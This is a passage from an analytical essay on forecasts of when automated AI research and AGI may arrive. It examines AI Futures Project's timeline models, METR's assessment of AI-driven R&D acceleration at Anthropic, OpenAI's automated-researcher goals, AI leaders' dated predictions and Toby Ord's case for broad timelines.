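$t$ never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$, however large $n$ gets. When $T_0$ is 4.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, that limit is 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon before the end of 2029 regardless of what AI can do at the start or what a superhuman coder requires. The waits in the table are not adjusted for cost or faster research, and they assume a working year of 2,000 hours.

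| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Wait with a constant doubling time | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of the requirement differed by a factor of about 80. This difference moves the date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by less than eight months on the accelerating curve.

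A Reddit user ran the actual simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although an AI with that horizon could do essentially nothing. The median moved to 2035 because some of the simulated futures used a constant doubling time. So the critic was right that current ability has almost no effect on the accelerating curve, but it had more effect on the forecast's median than on its early peak.

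The critic also objected that Lifland and Jurkovic used exactly 10% in every simulation, although few inputs affected the results more. They also gave the starting horizon no margin of error. One of their arguments for acceleration was that companies now release models sooner after training them. The critic pointed out that this makes recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, but the critic doubted this for AI, which has many more examples of short tasks to learn from.

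In an updated version, Lifland corrected several errors and let the 10% vary, though the critic thought most of the objections still applied. Lifland disagreed with the critic about method, and AI Futures Project has kept faster-than-exponential growth. The group argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point the horizon will be infinite. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it is only weak evidence about whether that will happen before 2029.

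### Effective compute and research taste

In the December 2025 model, the horizon depends on effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rather than on calendar time. The modellers extrapolate METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then simulate how quickly a company reaches that amount. The date moves later if investment slows and earlier if AI speeds up research.

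AI first automates coding, which lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company still has a limited number of chips to run them on. Further improvements in coding therefore help less and less once it is fully automated. The next stage depends on research taste, which is the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. An AI counts as a SAR when its research taste matches that of the company's top researcher.

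After that, the AI may improve itself faster and faster, or each improvement may take longer than the last. Suppose each doubling of ability requires three times as much research effort as the one before, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If a doubling also makes the AI four times as productive at research, the next doubling takes three quarters as long. If it makes the AI only twice as productive, the next doubling takes one and a half times as long, and further progress depends on adding more chips.

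The new model gave later dates mainly because AI Futures Project now expected AI to speed up research less before fully automating coding. The group wrote that this and other modelling changes had moved its views more than any new evidence about AI had. It also acknowledged that only some inputs came from data and the rest were intuitive guesses.

Its members then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032 because the model probably had unknown flaws and left out possible shortages of training data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. He had similarly moved the old model's result from the end of 2028 to 2030, and by December he was glad he had made that change.

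The model conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that an Automated Coder was no more than five years away. He thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. The next revisions all moved toward his intuition.

### A faster trend and a lower requirement

By the spring of 2026, the group had METR's revised horizons and results for three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote that agentic coding had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. Both men's medians moved earlier by well over a year.

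A simple extrapolation shows what each change does. If the horizon is $H_0$ now, the requirement is $R$ and the doubling time stays at $T$ months, the wait is

$$t=T\log_2\frac{R}{H_0}.$$

The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey. A requirement of three working years, or 6,000 hours, is 4,000 times that. Reaching it would take 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old pace.

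| Required horizon | Current doubling time | Date with a constant doubling time | Date if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | October 2031 | August 2029 |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | January 2031 | May 2029 |
| 3 years | 4 months | April 2030 | September 2028 |
| 1 year | 4 months | October 2029 | July 2028 |

With a constant doubling time, lowering the requirement to a third makes the date six to nine months earlier, and the faster trend makes it 15 to 18 months earlier. Whether the doubling time keeps shrinking matters about as much as the faster trend, and METR's data can't yet settle that question. The last date in the table is close to Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028, although his model also includes AI's effect on research and changes in the supply of chips.

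As less direct evidence, the group also cited its judgement that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would bring an Automated Coder in 2028. An objection in Second Thoughts was that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. A reply there noted that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the scenario's later events depend on faster research, where the shortfall was largest.

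### Coding uplift and revenue

By August the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They also called the dispute about faster-than-exponential growth a major weakness, because reasonable people could reach vastly different dates depending on their view of it. They thus conceded much of what the critic had said 14 months earlier.

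Their new favourite measure was coding uplift, how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolated the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift in August was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

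Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median figure, delays the date only to September 2028. The estimate of present uplift matters more because it is so uncertain. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an average of 4 in an April survey. A present uplift of 1.2 puts the date at May 2029, while 4 puts it at September 2027.

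The doubling time also relied heavily on staff surveys. Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which meant that the excess over 1 had doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because one of the models was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who sensed slower growth.

Lifland and colleagues argued that employees probably exaggerate, but that a constant exaggeration wouldn't change the doubling time. That is true if people always overstate the excess by the same factor, but the estimate of present uplift would still be too high and the forecast date too early. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording, and noted that in its own earlier research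 it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The group's other new measure was revenue. In December AI Futures Project had calculated that frontier AI companies, then earning about $20 billion a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if their revenue kept growing 4.1-fold a year. It also warned that nobody knows what revenue corresponds to AGI. At the same growth rate, revenue would reach $10 trillion in spring 2030, so a tenfold change in the threshold moves the date by less than two years.

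Estimates based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more convincing if different people had chosen the inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed widely about late dates, with 80% intervals of January 2027 to April 2030 and June 2027 to October 2070, respectively. These forecasts assumed companies would move as fast as technically feasible.

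### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 staff and examined data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also let them see test scores for unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7,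 and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower number could be because the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

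METR then guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. This argument by elimination depends on METR having considered every important alternative.

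Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by as much. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and didn't yet do research on its own.

METR saw no sign that shortages of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the study as it received more information, and it said it wasn't confident in its assessment.

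### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised Anthropic's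 own analysis within weeks.

McCandlish's reason is plausible, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. Naam called the secrecy irresponsible for a company that claimed its progress would soon double, and pointed out that OpenAI had published far more detailed data. Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but suggested on his blog, thezvi, that Congress should subpoena the full version.

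Some critics also questioned METR's independence because it depends on Anthropic for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must step aside. METR takes no money from AI companies, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the study.

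METR published some conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration in AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

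### The update of 10 November

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. At the lower end of that range, the median for TED-AI is 2028 or later, so the forecast is less certain than the post's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

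Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the authors called for one in the same post. A reader who gives a slowdown a 30% chance and expects it to delay TED-AI beyond 2027 would lower the 35–65% to about 25–46%.

The group started by estimating how much AI itself had accelerated progress. A rough calculation attributes 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 to AI, which adds 0.72 and means AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That was five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

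To speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, AI has to raise researchers' productivity by much more, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of research labour, for example, AI has to make researchers 2.9 times as productive.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
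|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out | late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method relies on simulations that the group had considered very unlikely. Each simulation uses a different set of plausible inputs, and only simulations in which AI has an unusually strong effect on research produce a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May gives a later date, because it rules out many of the simulations with the most explosive growth.

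A low prior probability would normally make a forecaster suspect the measurement too. Someone who trusted the August model completely would give a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance. If METR were ten times as likely to report such a figure when it was true as when it wasn't, its report would raise that chance only to 29%. The group reasonably had less faith in its model than this. It concluded that the model had been wrong and began looking for the reason, but couldn't identify one with confidence. In December it had moved its dates later, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. If METR is right, that correction went too far.

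The result depends heavily on METR's two estimates. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, its contribution falls from 1.7 to 1.45. Using the 1.4 from all developers' models and still attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI gives about 1.3, which thezvi reports was the top of the range that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Much less would then need explaining in the November update. But the first method in the table assumes only that the recent pace continues, whatever caused it, so doubts about AI's share affect it less than doubts about the pace do.

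### Doubts about 2027

Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should be shorter but thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. METR's report changed his mind less because he had already expected an acceleration, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing one for months. He warned that small errors in estimating how fast growth is accelerating can lead to large errors in the date, and that plans should allow for both 2027 and later.

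Naam objected that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work. Using data from inside the companies, he estimated that AI had an 80% success rate on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting the models' scores on the Epoch index into METR time horizons gives estimates 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He attributed the difference to real work being messier than benchmark tasks, which a computer must be able to grade.

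Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled people who are new to the task. An expert in the area might be up to ten times as fast, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had earlier estimated that horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies were a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, and that this gap wasn't growing quickly. On tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it found 50% horizons about 20 times longer than METR's.

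An 80% standard is also harder to meet when some tasks are faulty. If 15% of the requests are too vague for anyone to complete, AI has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and found that the remaining uncertainty didn't change his main conclusions.

His more important claim is that the gap is growing. He found that from June to October, OpenAI's real horizon lengthened much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. OpenAI's figures still show considerable progress. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. But OpenAI cautioned that staff may have changed which tasks they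 gave the agents, which could distort the trend in either direction.

The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, eight days after the AI Futures Project's update. OpenAI also measured its overall pace using its own version of the Epoch index, on which its best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. This was only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024, even though agents were doing 11 times as much work per researcher as before. Mother Jones reported that the finding strengthened the case of critics who take AI's risks seriously but doubt a runaway acceleration.

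The comparison with Anthropic is inexact because the two companies use different versions of the index and different baseline periods. Anthropic also started further behind, and Naam attributed much of the acceleration in its public models to catching up. He cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation, but that is only one of those inputs. Still, if AI assistance alone had nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, one would expect a larger effect at OpenAI too.

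Naam's data change a forecast date much more if the gap really is growing. If the gap stays at 33-fold, AI reaches a given horizon on real work five doublings later than on the benchmark, which is 20 months if each doubling takes four months. A forecaster who switches to real tasks should also lower the required horizon, because Lifland and others set it high partly to allow for messy work. Suppose an Automated Coder needs 80% reliability on real tasks that take a month. Starting from a 16-minute horizon in October 2026, AI would reach that level around the end of 2029 if the horizon doubled every four months, and around the end of 2032 if it doubled every eight.

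## March 2028 and other dates from AI company leaders

AI company leaders see results that outside forecasters don't, and they decide what their companies try to build. A date they give can therefore be a forecast, a goal or both, and OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a goal.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wanted an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025), Altman added that OpenAI might totally fail. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) reports that he chose this milestone because he would rather build an automated researcher and say what that meant than "satisfy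 everyone with a definition for AGI".

The definition has changed a little, however. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the 2028 system as fully autonomous and able to run independent research projects. In September 2026 OpenAI described a system that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend. A system could fit both descriptions, but OpenAI could claim to have met the second sooner.

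OpenAI didn't attach a probability to March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) notes that Altman had called the intern goal "plausible", and the company now reports "strong progress" towards the 2028 goal. Either phrase is compatible with a 20% or an 80% chance. The Information nevertheless presented the two goals as Pachocki's "very specific prediction".

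### Did OpenAI build the intern?

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that works under human direction and can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

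Much of the published evidence was about how heavily staff used AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power. They had also become less likely to ask colleagues for technical help. This suggests that the agents are useful, but it doesn't show that they can do long tasks, because a researcher could spend $600 a day on agents that do only short ones.

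Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that the agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January. But over half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for such interventions, but it also includes tasks several times longer, and OpenAI's account of the results doesn't show how well agents do on those.

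A second report, in November, covered more kinds of work. OpenAI found that agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) adds that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

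The same report also covers where the ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to people. For its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of these researchers had developed ideas in conversation with an agent, and one said his idea had worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas. Some complained that agents lacked research taste, although one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

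Between March and October, agents' unaided success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI rose from 13% to 35%, a 3.6-fold increase in the odds of success. By rough extrapolation, if the odds kept growing at that pace, the rate would reach about 92% by March 2028, and agents would handle nearly every task that takes a person most of a day. An automated researcher would also have to choose the question and notice when a month of work was not leading to a useful result, and OpenAI found that agents did very little high-level planning. The trend may also partly reflect changes in what staff delegated.

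OpenAI could also choose to miss its date. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily at about the time the company announced its intern. But restricting a single model may not delay research by much. In August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure systems, and the computing power allocated to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers then used more computing power on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

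### Three forecasts

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, have said when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Of the forecasts in the table, only Legg's include a numerical probability.

| Leader | Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2025 | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, "almost certainly no later than 2030" |
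| Hassabis | December 2025 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 5 to 10 years away |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The same | 2 to 3 years away |
| Legg | Late 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | AGI, presumably minimal | 65% before 2028 |

Amodei's phrase describes AI with the effect of a new country of highly intelligent people. A month earlier at Davos, he had forecast that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly every task in two or three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He reasoned mostly by extrapolation. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he had arrived at 2026 or 2027 by eyeballing how fast AI's abilities were improving.

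"Almost certainly no later than 2030" is a bolder claim than the better-remembered "2026 or 2027". Suppose "possibly" means a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and "almost certainly" means 95% by the end of 2030. Then most of the probability falls in 2028–2030, and only 5% is left for later dates. If the geniuses haven't arrived by the end of 2027, the chance of their arriving averages almost 60% a year for the next three years. Todd also thinks AGI could well come this decade, but he leaves a substantial chance that it comes much later.

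Readers commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a forum version of Todd's article, compared this forecast with one Amodei had made 18 months earlier about AI that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. One reader saw no contradiction because the milestones differ so much. Another agreed but thought Amodei had probably been too optimistic in the past.

Hassabis has changed his date far more. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025 and at around 2030, possibly sooner, in May 2026. In June he said three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By October he expected AGI within two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he says in the Wall Street Journal profile that Mint republished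 as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The Free Press Journal cautions that outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures.

Hassabis sets a demanding standard for AGI. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In April he said AI still lacked several abilities, including continuous learning from experience, reliable memory over long tasks and consistent reasoning. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress in agents, which he has called practice for AGI. 澎湃新闻 also points to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. That is weaker support because Isomorphic was still preparing for its first human trial, and designing drugs requires only part of what he means by AGI.

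The December and October ranges don't overlap. If both were 80% intervals, Hassabis would have gone from giving AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by October 2029 to giving it a 90% chance. To justify that change, he would need evidence at least 81 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't, and nothing he has cited is nearly that strong. He was more likely giving a rough best guess each time, so we can't infer much about his confidence from the ends of the ranges.

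Legg's forecast has changed little since 2009. That year, before he helped found DeepMind, he published a distribution with its peak in the mid-2020s and an expected value near 2028, according to Aigazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline*. Losey (2023), in *Shane Legg’s Vision*, reports that Legg still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that he later distinguished minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which can also produce exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

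Legg's estimate implies that if minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between late 2030 and late 2033. Hassabis's milestone is closer to full AGI, and he now expects it by late 2029. So Legg has the earlier headline date but the later forecast for a comparable system, unless he has since shortened his estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI.

In November 2026 Legg raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. The change is larger than it looks because less time was left. If "by 2028" always meant before the start of that year, his 50% in October 2023 implied a chance of about 15% a year, his 50% in late 2025 implied 29%, and his 65% with 13 months left implies 62%. If he means the end of 2028, the last figure is about 40%.

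Inc. Russia links the change to a run of scientific results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with Claude. The proof passed its main independent technical checks, but mathematicians do not yet fully understand it, and other results from the same weeks remain unverified. Inc. Russia drew the link itself, so these results may not be Legg's reason for the change.

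### What leaders know and what they want

AI company leaders learn how a new model performs months before the public does. They also know which experiments failed and how much computing power they have ordered. Outsiders can rarely check any of this. METR's researchers saw unreleased results at Anthropic, but Mother Jones notes that companies still decide whether to grant such access.

Leaders can also help make their dates come true. If Altman moves staff and chips to automated research, OpenAI becomes more likely to meet its March 2028 date. That influence makes his statements more informative about what OpenAI will attempt, but executives can't control how hard continual learning will be.

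But early dates help companies raise money. OpenAI announced its 2028 goal just as it completed a restructuring that opened new ways to raise capital (Shah, 2025, *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*). Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Zvi, *AI #195*). A date two years away may also attract talented engineers who would turn down a job with a payoff in 2045.

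Political motives are harder to judge. Tom's Guide, citing an interview with Axios, reports that Hassabis acknowledged using some urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take AGI more seriously. He may believe every date he gives and still choose the most urgent wording. But he also told the Wall Street Journal that wrong regulation is worse than none. A leader who wanted governments to leave the industry alone would have a reason to make AGI sound less imminent.

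Legg's forecast is the hardest to explain by self-interest, because he made it before he had a company to promote. Forecasts like his may have led to the companies rather than the reverse, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start companies to build it. This selection needn't involve dishonesty, but it makes agreement among founders weaker evidence. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's wider panel expected slower progress than the companies' leaders did.

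A listener can allow for these motives without ignoring the forecast. If a leader would announce "two to three years" with a probability of 90% when AGI is that close and 60% when it isn't, the announcement should raise a listener's estimate from 30% to 39%. A change in a leader's forecast is more informative, because a constant motive can't explain why Hassabis's date moved by about four years in ten months. Stronger competition for money or attention could explain some of that change.

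### How their short-term predictions have done

Todd found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts for the previous 18 months had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that anyone who read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. Leaders and former leaders were sometimes right when others weren't. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, which few others foresaw. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

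Other scorekeepers are harsher. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) notes that the deadline passed. In September 2026 AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted only one success among five settled predictions. The misses included Amodei's prediction, Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and it counts one that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd's rule treats it as nearly right.

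Todd's rule allows events to take up to three times as long as leaders say. For a six-month prediction, that adds at most a year. Applied to Hassabis's two to three years, the rule gives a range from October 2028 to October 2035. OpenAI's date of March 2028 was 29 months away when Altman announced it, so it could slip to as late as January 2033. These calculations assume that long forecasts slip in the same proportion as short ones, which there is little reason to expect. A product due in six months may already be running in the laboratory, but nobody has yet shown how to build some of the abilities on Hassabis's list.

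The recent record also comes from a single period of unusually fast progress. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will score well in such a period without any special insight, and will keep predicting it if progress slows. Few of the dates company leaders have given for AGI have passed, but Musk's is a reason for caution. Asked in May 2024 how long AGI would take, he answered, "Next year."

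Legg's forecast is the next with a number attached, but it will still be slow to grade. He would accept that minimal AGI had arrived only if a system passed tests of all the typical human cognitive tasks and teams of people then spent months searching for a weak point, with full access to its workings, and found none. A system finished in December 2027 couldn't meet this standard until well into 2028, and only if its developer gave the teams that access.

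## 2038, or no single date: the case for broad timelines

Most company leaders name a year or a short range and give no probabilities. Toby Ord argues that even a carefully calculated median is a poor summary of what anyone should believe. In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, he put his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He still gave 2038 in July.

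Ord defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. He chose this milestone because he thinks most work meant to help the arrival of AI go well needs to have had its effect by then.

Ord's distribution has a very long tail. A lognormal curve with a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 12 would reach 90% after 48 years, and his takes about twice as long.

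### Why Ord thinks everyone should be unsure

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Amodei thought powerful AI almost certain by 2030, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that anyone who gives a narrow range of years must think their peers have very little chance of seeing the question more clearly than they do, although an equal would see it more clearly half the time. The peers also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

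Combining forecasts can give a much wider range than any one of them. Suppose two forecasters both use lognormal curves with a log standard deviation of 0.5, one with a median of 4 years and the other with a median of 20. Their 80% intervals run from 2.1 to 7.6 years and from 10.5 to 38 years. A reader who trusts them equally gets an 80% interval from 2.6 to 30 years and a median of 8.9 years. The first forecaster puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within 8.9 years at 95%, and the second puts it at 5%. The reader's median therefore falls in a period when both forecasters think arrival is unlikely.

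Ord's second reason is that many experts have wide distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their curves had the same skewed shape and overlapped a lot. In Epoch AI's summary of leading estimates from that year, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

This overlap means that experts disagree less than their medians suggest, and Ord thinks some of the public argument is about emphasis. One side points out that AI could transform the world within a few years, and the other that it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than a few. Both can be right, as they are if we join Ord's three points with a lognormal curve on each side of the median. Transformative AI then has a 10% chance of arriving in the first three years and about a 19% chance between the tenth and the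 twentieth.

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve for AI that equals top experts, which had a median of 2030 but an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ord split its probability by US presidential term. The last two columns below show his figures rescaled, assuming the earlier terms ended without such AI.

| Presidential term | Forecast in early 2026 | If nothing by January 2029 | If nothing by January 2033 |
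|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | | |
| 2029–2033 | 35% | 49% | |
| 2033–2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | 33% | 65% |

An official who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. Ord imagines explaining the curve to a clever policymaker, who replies that apparently nobody has any idea when transformative AI will arrive. He thinks this reply understates how much information the curve contains but is still a much better summary than "4 years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

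Kokotajlo has since abandoned this forecast. In November 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave the same milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### How the median recedes

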